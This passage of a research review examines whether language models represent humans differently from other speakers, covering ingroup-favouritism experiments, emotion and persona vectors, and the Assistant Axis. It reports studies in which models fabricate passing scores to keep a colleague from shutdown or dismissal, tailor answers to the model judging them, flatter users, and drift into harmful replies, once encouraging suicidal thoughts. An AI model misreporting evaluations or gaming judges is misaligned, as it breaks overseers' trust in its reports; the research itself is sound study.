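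### Dividing points between two groups

Psychology experiments have found that people favour their own group when handing out rewards, even when the groups are meaningless. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 64 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to test whether the agents would favour their own group and whether they would still do so when the other group was human.

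On each turn, an agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. In one table, column 1 gave 18 points to the first recipient and 6 to the second, column 7 gave 12 to each, and column 13 gave 7 to the first and 18 to the second. The agent received nothing from its own choice and knew only which group each recipient belonged to. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so an agent that chose a low-numbered column favoured its own group.

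The researchers used three tables, which differed in how much the second recipient lost for each point the first gained. They also had agents divide points between two members of the same group, to see what the agents chose when they could not favor one group over the other. The table below gives the average column chosen.

| Loss to the second recipient per point gained by the first | One from each group | Two from own group | One from each group, with the other group described as human |
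|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.73 |
| About one point | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to their own group, the agents chose close to the even split in column 7. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents clearly favoured their own side, most of all when doing so required little sacrifice. In the last row, the average choice was near column 3, which gave 11 points to the agent's groupmate and took 10 from the other recipient. The favouritism disappeared in all three tables when the other group was human. It returned when the researchers planted text in the agents' profiles or memories to cast doubt on whether any real humans were taking part.

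Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the agents have absorbed favouritism from human writing but have also learned a norm of treating humans fairly. This norm restrains the favouritism only while the agents believe their partner is human. Such a norm would be a good candidate for part of a relationship template, because it would depend on who the partner is and concern what the agent owes them.

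There is good independent evidence for the first tendency. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, as did some post-trained models. Models can therefore learn this favouritism from predicting human text, without any training to be an assistant.

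The evidence for the norm is weaker, because the word "human" may simply prompt fairness. It is an odd way to describe the members of another school group, and it may suggest to the model that the exercise is a test of how AIs treat people. The return of favouritism is consistent with both explanations, because text that denies the presence of humans would weaken the word's effect as well as any belief that humans are present.

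The agents' own identity is also unclear. Their prompts described them as middle-school students, and one agent explained a lopsided choice by saying it wanted to support its classmate. The prompts that Wang and colleagues published never identify the agents or their classmates as AIs. The favouritism in the first condition is what we would expect from a model playing a loyal schoolchild, so it is poor evidence that AIs side with other AIs.

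A small change to the experiment could help separate the two explanations. The prompt could describe the agent's own classmates as human and leave the other group undescribed. If the word "human" prompts fairness, the agents should choose near column 7. If the agents have a norm against disadvantaging humans, they should go on favouring their classmates, because the norm would not apply to the other group.

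### Protecting a colleague

If models had a strong norm about humans, it should also affect how far they will go to protect one. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication study on the forum LessWrong, tests whether models misbehave to save a colleague. The model has to assess a colleague whose work doesn't meet the required standard, and it could misbehave by, for example, inventing a passing score. If the score is low, an AI colleague will be shut down, while a human colleague will be fired. The task is otherwise the same, including a note in the model's memory about how well it and the colleague have worked together.

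Across the four models in this comparison, the rate of misconduct didn't differ significantly between AI and human colleagues. The models did register whether the colleague was a human or an AI. A second model that read their reports without seeing the original instructions identified the human colleague as a person at least 99.8% of the time and the AI colleague as an AI at least 95.7% of the time.

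The study could easily have missed smaller differences. It gives both 50 and 100 as its sample size. If both rates were near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 20 percentage points with 50 runs on each side and about 14 with 100. Shutdown and dismissal are also not equally bad, because a person who loses a job can find another. A model that cared more about humans might therefore still misbehave equally often in the two cases.

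The history between the two colleagues made a clearer difference. In the study's tests with AI colleagues, models generally did more to protect those with a record of good cooperation. This suggests that the models respond to a relationship between colleagues, which applies to AIs at least as readily as to people. The general machinery account predicts this, since loyalty to a good colleague is common in stories and ordinary life.

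The researchers also measured the behaviour at three points in the post-training of OLMo-3-7B, again with AI colleagues. The combined rate of four kinds of misconduct was 16.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 17.5% after the next stage and 15.1% in the final model. The tendency was therefore already present after supervised fine-tuning, and later training changed the kinds of misconduct but did little to reduce the overall rate. The base model couldn't use the tools that the test requires, so the origin of the tendency remains unknown.

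### Preferring text written by AI

A model might favour other AIs even when nobody tells it that they are AIs. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. Nothing in the prompt identified the writers.

To check whether the AI descriptions were just better, the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who wrote each description. The table shows how often each group picked the AI's version.

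| Item | Written by GPT-4: people / models | Written by GPT-3.5: people / models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% / 89% | 29% / 66% |
| Papers | 61% / 78% | 49% / 60% |
| Films | 58% / 70% | 57% / 56% |

The models chose the AI's version more often than people did in five of the six comparisons, by a very wide margin for products. Only 13 people rated the items, six for each kind, so the human percentages are rough. Laurito and colleagues describe the result as a possible implicit bias against humans as a class, but they attribute the effect to style and didn't test whether the models recognised AI authorship.

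If models were siding with their own kind, we might expect each to like its own writing best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same choices to look for such a preference. After allowing for how attractive each writer's text was to everyone, and for how much each model liked AI text in general, Żatuchin calculated

own-text premium = average rate for own text − average rate for other models' text

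The premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no premium. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The models seem to prefer the same kind of prose, and a user who writes that way would benefit as much as another AI would. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question bears on its business.

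When models know who the author is, the preference can reverse. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. People and 13 language models then chose which of two passages better matched a given style.

The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels and 29.8% of the time with correct labels. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that GPT-4's text appeared to be Queneau's, the figure rose to 64.1%. The label made a difference of 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 among 556 people. The effect persisted when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's reputation can't be the main reason.

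Loyalty to other AIs can't explain both sets of results, because it would have to make models favour AI writing when they aren't told who wrote it and reject it when they are. More likely, the models learned from human text and later training to prefer polished prose and to share the common opinion that machines are poor artists. That opinion involves a concept of humans as distinct from AIs, and it clearly affects the models' choices. But an opinion about who writes well doesn't imply any obligation to the writers.

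### Telling one AI from another

Models also adjust to which AI they are dealing with. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "interlocutor awareness" for the ability to infer a conversation partner's identity and characteristics. They tested it only between language models.

In the first test, models had to name the family that had produced a piece of text, such as GPT, Claude or Llama. The models did best with their own family, and many identified it more than 90% of the time. But this may be partly because they tend to guess their own family. On maths problems, GPT models recognised their own family with an F1 score, which penalises false alarms, of only 0.37. If five families appeared equally often, a model that always named its own family would identify all of that family's text but score only 0.33.

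For other families, accuracy was higher for models released early enough for their output to be in the guesser's training data (33.8%) than for newer ones (14.9%).

The researchers then told models who their partner was. In one experiment, a model explained a maths problem to another model that had to solve it. Telling the explainer the solver's name raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%, apparently because the explanations became more structured. Strong solvers gained almost nothing, and one of the four explainers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did about equally well with or without the name. In another experiment, models answered questions and a language model judged the answers. Most models won more comparisons when they knew which model was judging. The researchers interpret this as the models tailoring their answers to the judge's preferences.

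Models also tailor explanations to AI partners and give them sycophantic answers, so neither behaviour in a chat with a person is a sign of a representation reserved for humans. Choi and colleagues included no human partners and measured only behaviour, not activations, so a model could still use one mechanism for people and another for AIs. It may be more natural for a network to keep track of "the other speaker", whoever that is, as some models appear to do when they represent emotions.

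## Whether the representation belongs to humans or to any other speaker

To reply well to a user who writes, "I'm terrified about tomorrow's operation," a chat model has to represent that someone is afraid and that this person isn't the one replying. It might have a representation for users' fear or humans' fear. Or, as the general machinery account predicts, it might have one for the other speaker's fear, and use the same representation to write a nurse's reply to a frightened patient in a hospital drama.

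*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that learning to predict text teaches a network to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote it. This is a reason to expect the representation to apply to any speaker, because the skill applies to any author and very few of the authors in a web-sized collection of text are users talking to an AI.

### An experiment with two speakers

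In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of emotion belong to humans or to any other speaker. They needed conversations in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. In ordinary chats, good news usually gets a cheerful reply, so a probe trained on them couldn't separate one speaker's cheerfulness from the other's.

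They therefore had the model write dialogues between a person and an AI about everyday events, such as a car towed from its owner's driveway. The instructions gave each speaker a random emotion to show without naming it, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. The researchers put the dialogues into the standard chat format and collected activations separately from the human's and the assistant's turns. This gave them four directions for each of 171 emotions: the human's emotion and the assistant's emotion, each read on the human's turns and on the assistant's turns.

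The table shows what the four probes would find in a hypothetical network that represents anger with only two numbers, if the network encoded who is angry and if it instead encoded whether the angry one is speaking.

| Probe | Code for who is angry | Code for whether the angry one is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Human's anger, on the human's turns | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Human's anger, on the assistant's turns | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
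| Assistant's anger, on the human's turns | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Assistant's anger, on the assistant's turns | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

A model could represent anger according to who is angry, or according to whether the angry party is speaking. If it tracks who is angry, it would represent the human's anger with the same direction on both speakers' turns, and that direction would have nothing in common with the one for the assistant's anger. If it tracks whether the angry party is speaking, the direction for the human's anger would change when the assistant starts to talk, and the same direction would represent the current speaker's anger whether that speaker is the human or the assistant.

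Claude's emotion directions fit the last column. The direction for the human's emotion on the human's turns was very similar to the direction for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns. The two directions for the other speaker's emotion were also very similar to each other, but nearly perpendicular to those for the current speaker's emotion. Emotions were arranged in much the same way in both groups, with similar emotions close together. The model seems to have separate but similarly organized representations of the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, whether the current speaker is the human or the assistant.

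As a control, the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", both in plain transcripts and in dialogues presented as a story told by the assistant, and got very similar directions each time. The control isn't perfect, because the dialogue may still reveal that one speaker is an AI. But directions taken from short stories about ordinary people also aligned with the present-speaker directions, so Claude uses much the same emotion representations for a fictional character as for itself and its user. Models can represent whether a partner is human or an AI, as Metzgar's probe suggested, but Claude's emotion representations don't appear to depend on that distinction.

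### How one speaker's emotion affects the other

The other-speaker directions also influence what Claude writes. Sofroniew and colleagues sent it the message "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply. Steering toward the present speaker's fear made it write like a frightened person who didn't know what to do. Steering toward the other speaker's fear made it offer reassurance, beginning with "You're safe." Steering toward the other speaker's anger made it apologize.

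Some of these edits probably pushed the model outside its normal range, because not every reply made sense. When the edit used the other speaker's surprise, for example, Claude introduced itself as a personal chauffeur at a luxury car dealership.

The researchers also checked which of the present speaker's emotions were represented most similarly to each of the other speaker's emotions. Anger in the other speaker was closest to the present speaker being sorry, guilty and docile, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. Fear in the other speaker was closest to the present speaker being valiant, though being afraid was also among the closest. Nervousness in the other speaker was closest to the present speaker being impatient and grumpy, yet steering along that direction made Claude write, "Don't worry, I'm here to help," so these similarities don't reliably predict how the model will respond.

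There was a more general pattern in how intense the emotions were, which psychologists call arousal. Panic has high arousal and gloom has low arousal. A language model rated the arousal of every emotion. Then, for each emotion e in the other speaker, the researchers averaged the arousal of the present speaker's emotions f, giving more weight to those with similar directions:

arousal evoked by e = Σ similarity(e, f) × arousal(f) / Σ similarity(e, f)

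More intense emotions in the other speaker tended to resemble calmer present-speaker emotions, with a correlation of −0.47. That accounts for about 22% of the variation, so there are many exceptions. The pleasantness of the other speaker's emotion was almost uncorrelated with the pleasantness of the present-speaker emotions it resembled (0.07).

This pattern is relational because it connects one party's state to a suitable response from the other. It is closer to a stance toward people than a model's estimate of a user's age or income is. But a good receptionist responds to a furious guest in the same way, and the model could have learned the pattern from any text in which people calm each other down. Since the other-speaker directions are so similar on both speakers' turns, we would expect the same pattern when the model writes a user calming an agitated assistant, where an obligation that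 the assistant owes to humans wouldn't apply.

The pattern may also come partly from how the dialogues were written. Claude had to act out random pairs of emotions, and it may have done so more convincingly when the pair was natural, such as an angry customer and an apologetic assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this problem, but add that because Claude wrote the dialogues, this bias could still reflect how it expects people to react to each other.

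### What the emotion experiment could miss

Emotions are only one part of a relationship. Trust, duty and authority could each have a representation used only for users or for humans, and this experiment wouldn't have found it. Even for emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues say they can't rule out representations specific to the assistant.

Two very similar directions can also differ in a way that matters. Suppose the network represents the other speaker's anger as (0, 1, 0) when the speaker is an AI and (0, 1, 0.3) when the speaker is a human. The third number distinguishes humans from AIs, but the cosine similarity is still 1 / √1.09 ≈ 0.96.

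The analysis might have removed a representation specific to humans. To get the emotion directions from stories, the researchers subtracted the average activation across all the emotions. If they did the same with the dialogues, they removed anything that stayed constant across emotions. That would include a component meaning "the other speaker is the person I serve," which would be present whether the user was furious or delighted.

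The emotion directions are also mostly local, meaning they track the emotion that matters for the next few words. When a text mentions a calm friend again, for example as "her", the direction for calm becomes active again. To look for a more lasting representation, the researchers trained a probe on dialogues in which some speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 39–83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

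A network can look back at earlier tokens when a speaker's mood becomes relevant, so it doesn't need to keep a lasting record of that mood. A relationship template could work the same way, in which case researchers might find it only at the points where the network computes how the assistant will treat somebody, such as the start of a reply.

The evidence for separate present-speaker and other-speaker directions comes from one model, and the replications concern the simpler directions taken from stories. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a similar arrangement of emotions in the base version of Gemma-2-27B, so a model can learn it without being trained as an assistant. Much of this arrangement was already present in the fixed lists of numbers that the network assigns to tokens before processing any context. *Where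 Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) recovered the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions in two more open models. Repeating the dialogue experiment in a base model would be more informative for this question.

### Traits, harm and position in a conversation

A similar arrangement exists for personality traits. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) had a user and an assistant take turns describing eight characters, each with one of 15 traits such as brave or organized. They tried to read the traits from Qwen3-32B's activations. A probe limited to one set of directions for every character was 29% accurate, while a probe with two sets was 47% accurate because the network used one set for the character being described and another for the previous one.

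With more sets available, one specialised in earlier characters described by the same speaker, whether the user or the assistant. None of the sets belonged permanently to the user.

Bogdan and Lindsey then had the user and the assistant each describe themselves in one turn. If the network represented its user differently from other speakers, the probe should have behaved differently on that turn, but the results were practically unchanged. The only asymmetry was that traits mentioned by the user stayed readable slightly longer than those mentioned by the assistant. However, the prompt framed the exchange as a game in which players could describe either themselves or an invented character, so the model may have treated "me" as just another character.

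Even when a trait can be read, the model may use it only for some purposes. Qwen used what it had stored about the previous character to judge whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits, but not to answer whether anyone on the list was tall. If a model stores facts about its user in the same way, those facts may influence only some of its behaviour.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) also swapped the speakers' roles, in scenarios about harm. It found a direction for the concept of pain in 25 open models by contrasting painful situations with frightening, unpleasant and neutral ones. In chats, the activations just before the reply were further toward pain when the user had mistreated the assistant than when the user had described their own suffering. The gap was 1.07 standard deviations when the scenarios were worded to apply to anyone.

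They then had the assistant speak the user's lines, so the user was about to reply. The gap was still 0.98. It didn't shrink when they removed the chat format and introduced the replying speaker as Marie Curie or a talking teapot. These figures are scaled separately for each condition, which can hide a loss. On the original scale, a median of 77% of the gap remained after the role swap, but only 64% remained along a random direction, so the loss is poor evidence that the direction is specific to the assistant.

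The simplest explanation is that this direction tracks harm to whoever speaks next. Tagliabue and colleagues consider these tests exploratory, partly because a one-line introduction may not make a model take on a character.

### Keeping beliefs apart

A model also has to separate the facts from what people believe. Suppose Anna leaves her keys on the table and Ben moves them to a drawer while she is out. The model should represent both that the keys are in the drawer and that Anna thinks they are on the table.

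In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, stories about false beliefs. Linear probes could decode both the character's belief and the view of an all-knowing reader, and editing these representations changed how well the models reasoned about beliefs. The "self" in the title is the all-knowing reader and the "other" is a character in the story, so the result doesn't show that the models represent the user in a special way. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, the representation of the reader's view is fairly stable, but that of other people's beliefs changes with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter.

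*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) describes more of the mechanism, using stories in which two characters change the state of two objects and may or may not see what the other does. The network gives the characters, objects and states tags that record their order in the story. It stores the tags for a character, an object and its state together, at the token for the state. When asked what a character believes about an object, the network uses these tags to find the matching state, then retrieves the word for it. If the text includes a statement that one character can see the other, the network creates another tag for this relation and uses it to update the observer's beliefs.

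This mechanism identifies characters by their order, so it would work for anybody in a text. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes another general mechanism, in which beliefs and facts share a slot and the network separates them by how it routes information.

Language models often fail to separate what someone believes from what is true. For example, the 2026 World Cup final was in New Jersey. If a model has just read that James believes it was in Los Angeles, it may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really was, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. *Mechanist* (2026) found such errors across GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, Pythia and OLMo models. It also found that the ability to separate belief from reality develops during training along with particular attention heads.

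Stating a user's mistaken belief as fact would look sycophantic, but the model has no reason to please James, who isn't the user. Some apparent deference to users may therefore be a general failure to distinguish what somebody believes from what is true. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wang, Li and colleagues found that models defer more to a user's opinion than to a third party's. To test whether models have a separate mechanism for users, researchers could attribute the same false belief to James, to the user and to a character in a novel, then compare which attention heads carry it.

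### A mark for the assistant's own turns

At least one internal representation distinguishes the assistant from all other speakers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text into a conversation as an assistant message, a user message or a system message. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version were separate from those for the other two, which were close together. Seven of those 13 models could also identify their own messages, and no model without this separation could.

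The researchers then edited the mark in six of these seven models. In each layer, they set the activations for an assistant message along eight directions to the values they would have in a user message. All six models stopped identifying the message as their own.

The mark also affects behaviour when nobody asks who wrote what. In a guessing game, one player wrote a message saying they had chosen the secret number. A model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message, and make a guess if the user did. In the models that could play the game reliably, editing the mark changed which role they took.

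A permanent difference between the assistant's turns and everyone else's is compatible with the emotion experiment, because subtracting the average would remove any difference that is the same for every emotion. This difference doesn't identify humans specifically, because the models represented system messages much like user messages, and system messages often come from a company's software.

*Many Are My Names* also found that speakers are only partly interchangeable. When the assistant plays a role, its activations keep a core of features associated with the assistant, but characters in the stories it writes lack this core. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) likewise reports that the assistant is structurally distinct in a model's internal representations.

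A network could combine these parts into something like a relationship template without having a specific representation of humans. It would represent the other speaker the same way it does in a story and mark the current turn as the assistant's. Post-training would then teach it how a speaker marked as the assistant should treat the other speaker. One of Sofroniew and colleagues' smaller tests fits this idea. They gave Claude eight messages with very different moods, including a complaint about a useless answer and a remark about 3,000-year-old honey. Each time, the direction for "loving" became more active between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

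This warmth may predate post-training. When a lonely user said that Claude was the only one who really listened, the "loving" direction was highly active in both the base and post-trained models. The base model may have learned from its training text that an assistant's replies are usually kind.

Researchers could test the combined explanation by steering toward "the other speaker is afraid" on the assistant's turns and on the user's turns in the same conversation. If the assistant offers more reassurance than the user, and removing the assistant's mark eliminates the difference, then the assistant's care for a frightened person depends partly on its role. If both speakers offer the same amount of reassurance, the model is probably using a general rule about how people in a conversation respond to fear.

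## The assistant's own character and its stance toward users

An assistant's conduct toward users could come from its character, just as a kind nurse reassures frightened patients and is also kind to their families and to the cleaner. Researchers can find many character traits in a model's activations, and several affect how the model treats people.

### How researchers build a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they studied three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up).

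To build a vector for evil, researchers ask a model the same questions under two opposite instructions, one to be evil and one to be harmless. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction. A second model scores each reply for how evil and how coherent it is, and the researchers keep only the replies that pass on both. The vector is the difference between the average activations, at one layer, for the two sets of replies:

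v = average for evil replies − average for harmless replies

The projection of an activation h measures how far it lies along this direction:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

Here h · v is calculated like a linear probe's score, with v as the weights, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose v is (3, 4), with length 5. If a model's activations average (1, 2) while it answers ordinary questions, the projection is (3 + 8) / 5 = 2.2. If fine-tuning moves the average to (2.5, 3), the projection rises to (7.5 + 12) / 5 = 3.9, a shift of 1.7 toward evil.

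Chen's team found that persona vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning changed a model's personality, as *Where is the Mind?* recounts. Steering along the vectors also worked, since adding a vector induced the behaviour and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steer with

h′ = h + c × μ × v / |v|

where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. Setting c to 0.1 therefore pushes every activation by a tenth of the typical length, which makes pushes comparable between different stages of training.

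Predicting a model's behaviour from its training data alone seems harder. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of training data that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Of eight persona directions, only the one for sycophancy separated the two sets on every fact, and the paper calls that result hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment. On three facts, the direction for evil ranked the two sets in the opposite order from the direction for sycophancy.

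### Whether "evil" and "sycophantic" describe a relationship

The questions that produce the vectors don't isolate how the assistant treats its user, although "evil" and "sycophantic" both seem to describe how one party treats another. Sycophancy requires someone to flatter, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues define evil as actively seeking to harm or manipulate humans. In one question, the user has found a neighbour's wallet full of cash, and the evil reply is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet, which harms the neighbour but makes the user richer. A vector built from such replies probably captures a willingness to harm people in general, and may include little about what the assistant owes the person asking.

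The vectors can also be extracted from base models, before there is an assistant. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm...") and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do with the wallet. The vectors from these stories still steered the post-trained assistant. The researchers could extract useful vectors after 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pre-training, or about 13 billion tokens. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, yet they also worked on the post-trained model.

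Post-training mostly changed how strongly the model expressed the traits. Evil and sycophancy fell most when developers trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. When the model flatters a user, it therefore seems to draw on the same representation it uses for a story in which Alex flatters his boss, as the general machinery account predicts.

Changing the character's role can also change how it treats the user. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for roles such as a sceptic and a judge. In Gemma, the best role vector reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made for that purpose, and in Qwen, 98% as much. The role vectors had a low cosine similarity with the sycophancy vector, but they could still act through the same mechanism in later layers. A sceptic is harder to sway whoever is speaking, so this reduction doesn't require a change in how the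 model represents its user.

A relationship includes what one party expects from the other as well as what it gives. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built separate vectors for altruism and expected altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. In a game where the model decides how much of $100 to give another player, steering toward altruism raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. The expected-altruism vector worked better than the altruism vector for changing how much the model expected the other player to give. The two vectors overlap only partly, so a model could become more generous without expecting more generosity in return.

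A model's tone can be a poor guide to its stance. When Sun and Zhang steered the model with a vector for forgiveness in a game with a partner who had betrayed it, the model wrote more about rebuilding confidence but sent the partner less money.

### Traits that models already show

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Many of the traits concern particular relationships, such as a clinician's empathy with patients or a teacher's patience with pupils. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering raised the score by no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and steering raised the score by at least 10 points.

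Both models were naturally empathetic in the clinician's role and naturally good at acknowledging and repairing their mistakes. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable, and these judgements matched the models' defaults for 16 of them. Most of the teaching traits and all nine traits for carrying out tasks were also natural.

A relationship template would produce considerate conduct in both the clinic and the classroom. But developers could also have rewarded such conduct separately in each setting. Zeng and colleagues also only steered *toward* each trait, which leaves little room for change when a score is already high. It would be more informative to steer the model away from empathy with patients and check whether it also becomes less patient with pupils.

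Failing to find a vector for a trait doesn't show that the model lacks the trait. gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil replies, so the researchers had nothing to average into an "evil" vector. They took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, and it worked in the original model.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps whole characters instead of single traits. The researchers had three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and hive minds. In each role, the models answered 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The researchers averaged the activations from replies that fitted the role and did the same for the models' default character.

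They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters tended to be at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as

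axis = average for the default assistant − average for the roles

and this was similar to the main direction in every model.

Steering models away from the assistant's end made them more likely to take on the identity of a role they were given. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

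To test whether the axis predates post-training, the researchers steered two base models along axes taken from their post-trained versions and had them continue sentences such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant's end produced more speakers who were supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer who had a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as kinder and more helpful. Much of the assistant's character seems to come from helpful humans in the training text, and the idea that it is an AI seems to be added later.

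Therapists and consultants work for other people, so the axis may include part of a stance toward those people. It can't include the whole stance, though, because angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, yet models playing a demon gave harmful answers to harmful requests more often than models playing an angel.

Some of the smaller directions look more relational. In Gemma, the third direction runs from solitary occupations such as archaeologist and collector to teachers, tutors and assistants. In Qwen, it runs from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and spies. But Llama's runs roughly from passionate characters to robotic ones, and Lu and colleagues present all three interpretations as tentative. This method hasn't found a direction shared by the three models for how a character relates to people.

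### Conversations that move the assistant

The default assistant's position on the axis changes with the kind of conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistant stayed near its usual position during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

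The content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant's end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away.

The assistant's character may be less stable in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models as coding agents in long sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in how they described themselves and in their style of speech.

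A model is more likely to do harm when it is far from its usual character. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Across many roles in Qwen, Gemma and Llama, position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

To limit the drift, the researchers set a floor τ under the activations' projection onto the axis. With an axis v of length 1, the edit is

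h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 4 and the projection is 2.5, the edit adds 1.5 times v, which raises the projection to 4. It leaves a projection of 5 unchanged. The edit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that made the model play a harmful character, without lowering its scores on tests of ability.

The model's character becomes less stable in conversations with distressed users. We might expect a relationship template to have more influence there, because a helpful assistant should take particular care of someone in distress. This counts against the idea that the Assistant Axis *is* the template, though it doesn't rule out a template elsewhere in the network. Some of the movement along the axis may also be harmless, because comforting someone requires different language from reviewing their code.

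### A vector for seeking a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a vector for relationship-seeking, which is much closer to a stance toward the user. A relationship-seeking model behaves as if it wants the user's company. As they define it, such a model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have lived through things, gradually discloses more about itself and signals that it is invested in the user.

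Other language models wrote conversations with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and the other formal and distant. The researchers trained on about 15,900 of these examples. Rather than subtracting averages, they adjusted the vector v itself until adding it to Llama-3.1-70B's activations made the relationship-seeking replies more likely. For each reply, let

gain = ln(probability with the vector) − ln(probability without it)

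When the vector is added, the loss for one example is

loss = −ln σ(0.1 × (gain for seeking reply − gain for distant reply))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A vector with no effect has a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If the vector raises the log-probability of the seeking reply by 2 and lowers that of the distant reply by 3, the difference is 5 and the loss falls to −ln σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47. About half the time, training subtracts the vector and rewards the distant reply, so that one vector works in both directions.

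The researchers tested many layers and chose layer 31, where steering had a strong effect with little loss of coherence. In a test with 297 people, the model was rated steadily more relationship-seeking as steering grew stronger, while ratings of its coherence showed no clear trend. The effect was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner partway through a conversation, its score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for models given their manner through a prompt.

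In a four-week trial with 2,028 adults in the UK, people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, with no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

Steering toward relationship-seeking also increased sycophancy, from 36.9% at the most distant setting to 88.6% at the most relationship-seeking. A single edit can therefore change both how much closeness the assistant seems to seek and how readily it agrees with the user. The model's scores on other tests had begun to fall at those two extremes, so general damage to the model may explain some of the change.

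The vector could combine several unrelated directions, for humour, emotional language and agreement, rather than reflect a single representation of closeness, because training rewarded anything that made the chosen replies more likely. Kirk and colleagues could test this by removing the part of the vector that lies along a separately built sycophancy vector, then steering with what remains. If this still increased sycophancy, it would be harder to treat closeness and sycophancy as separate components.

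### Training a model to be warm

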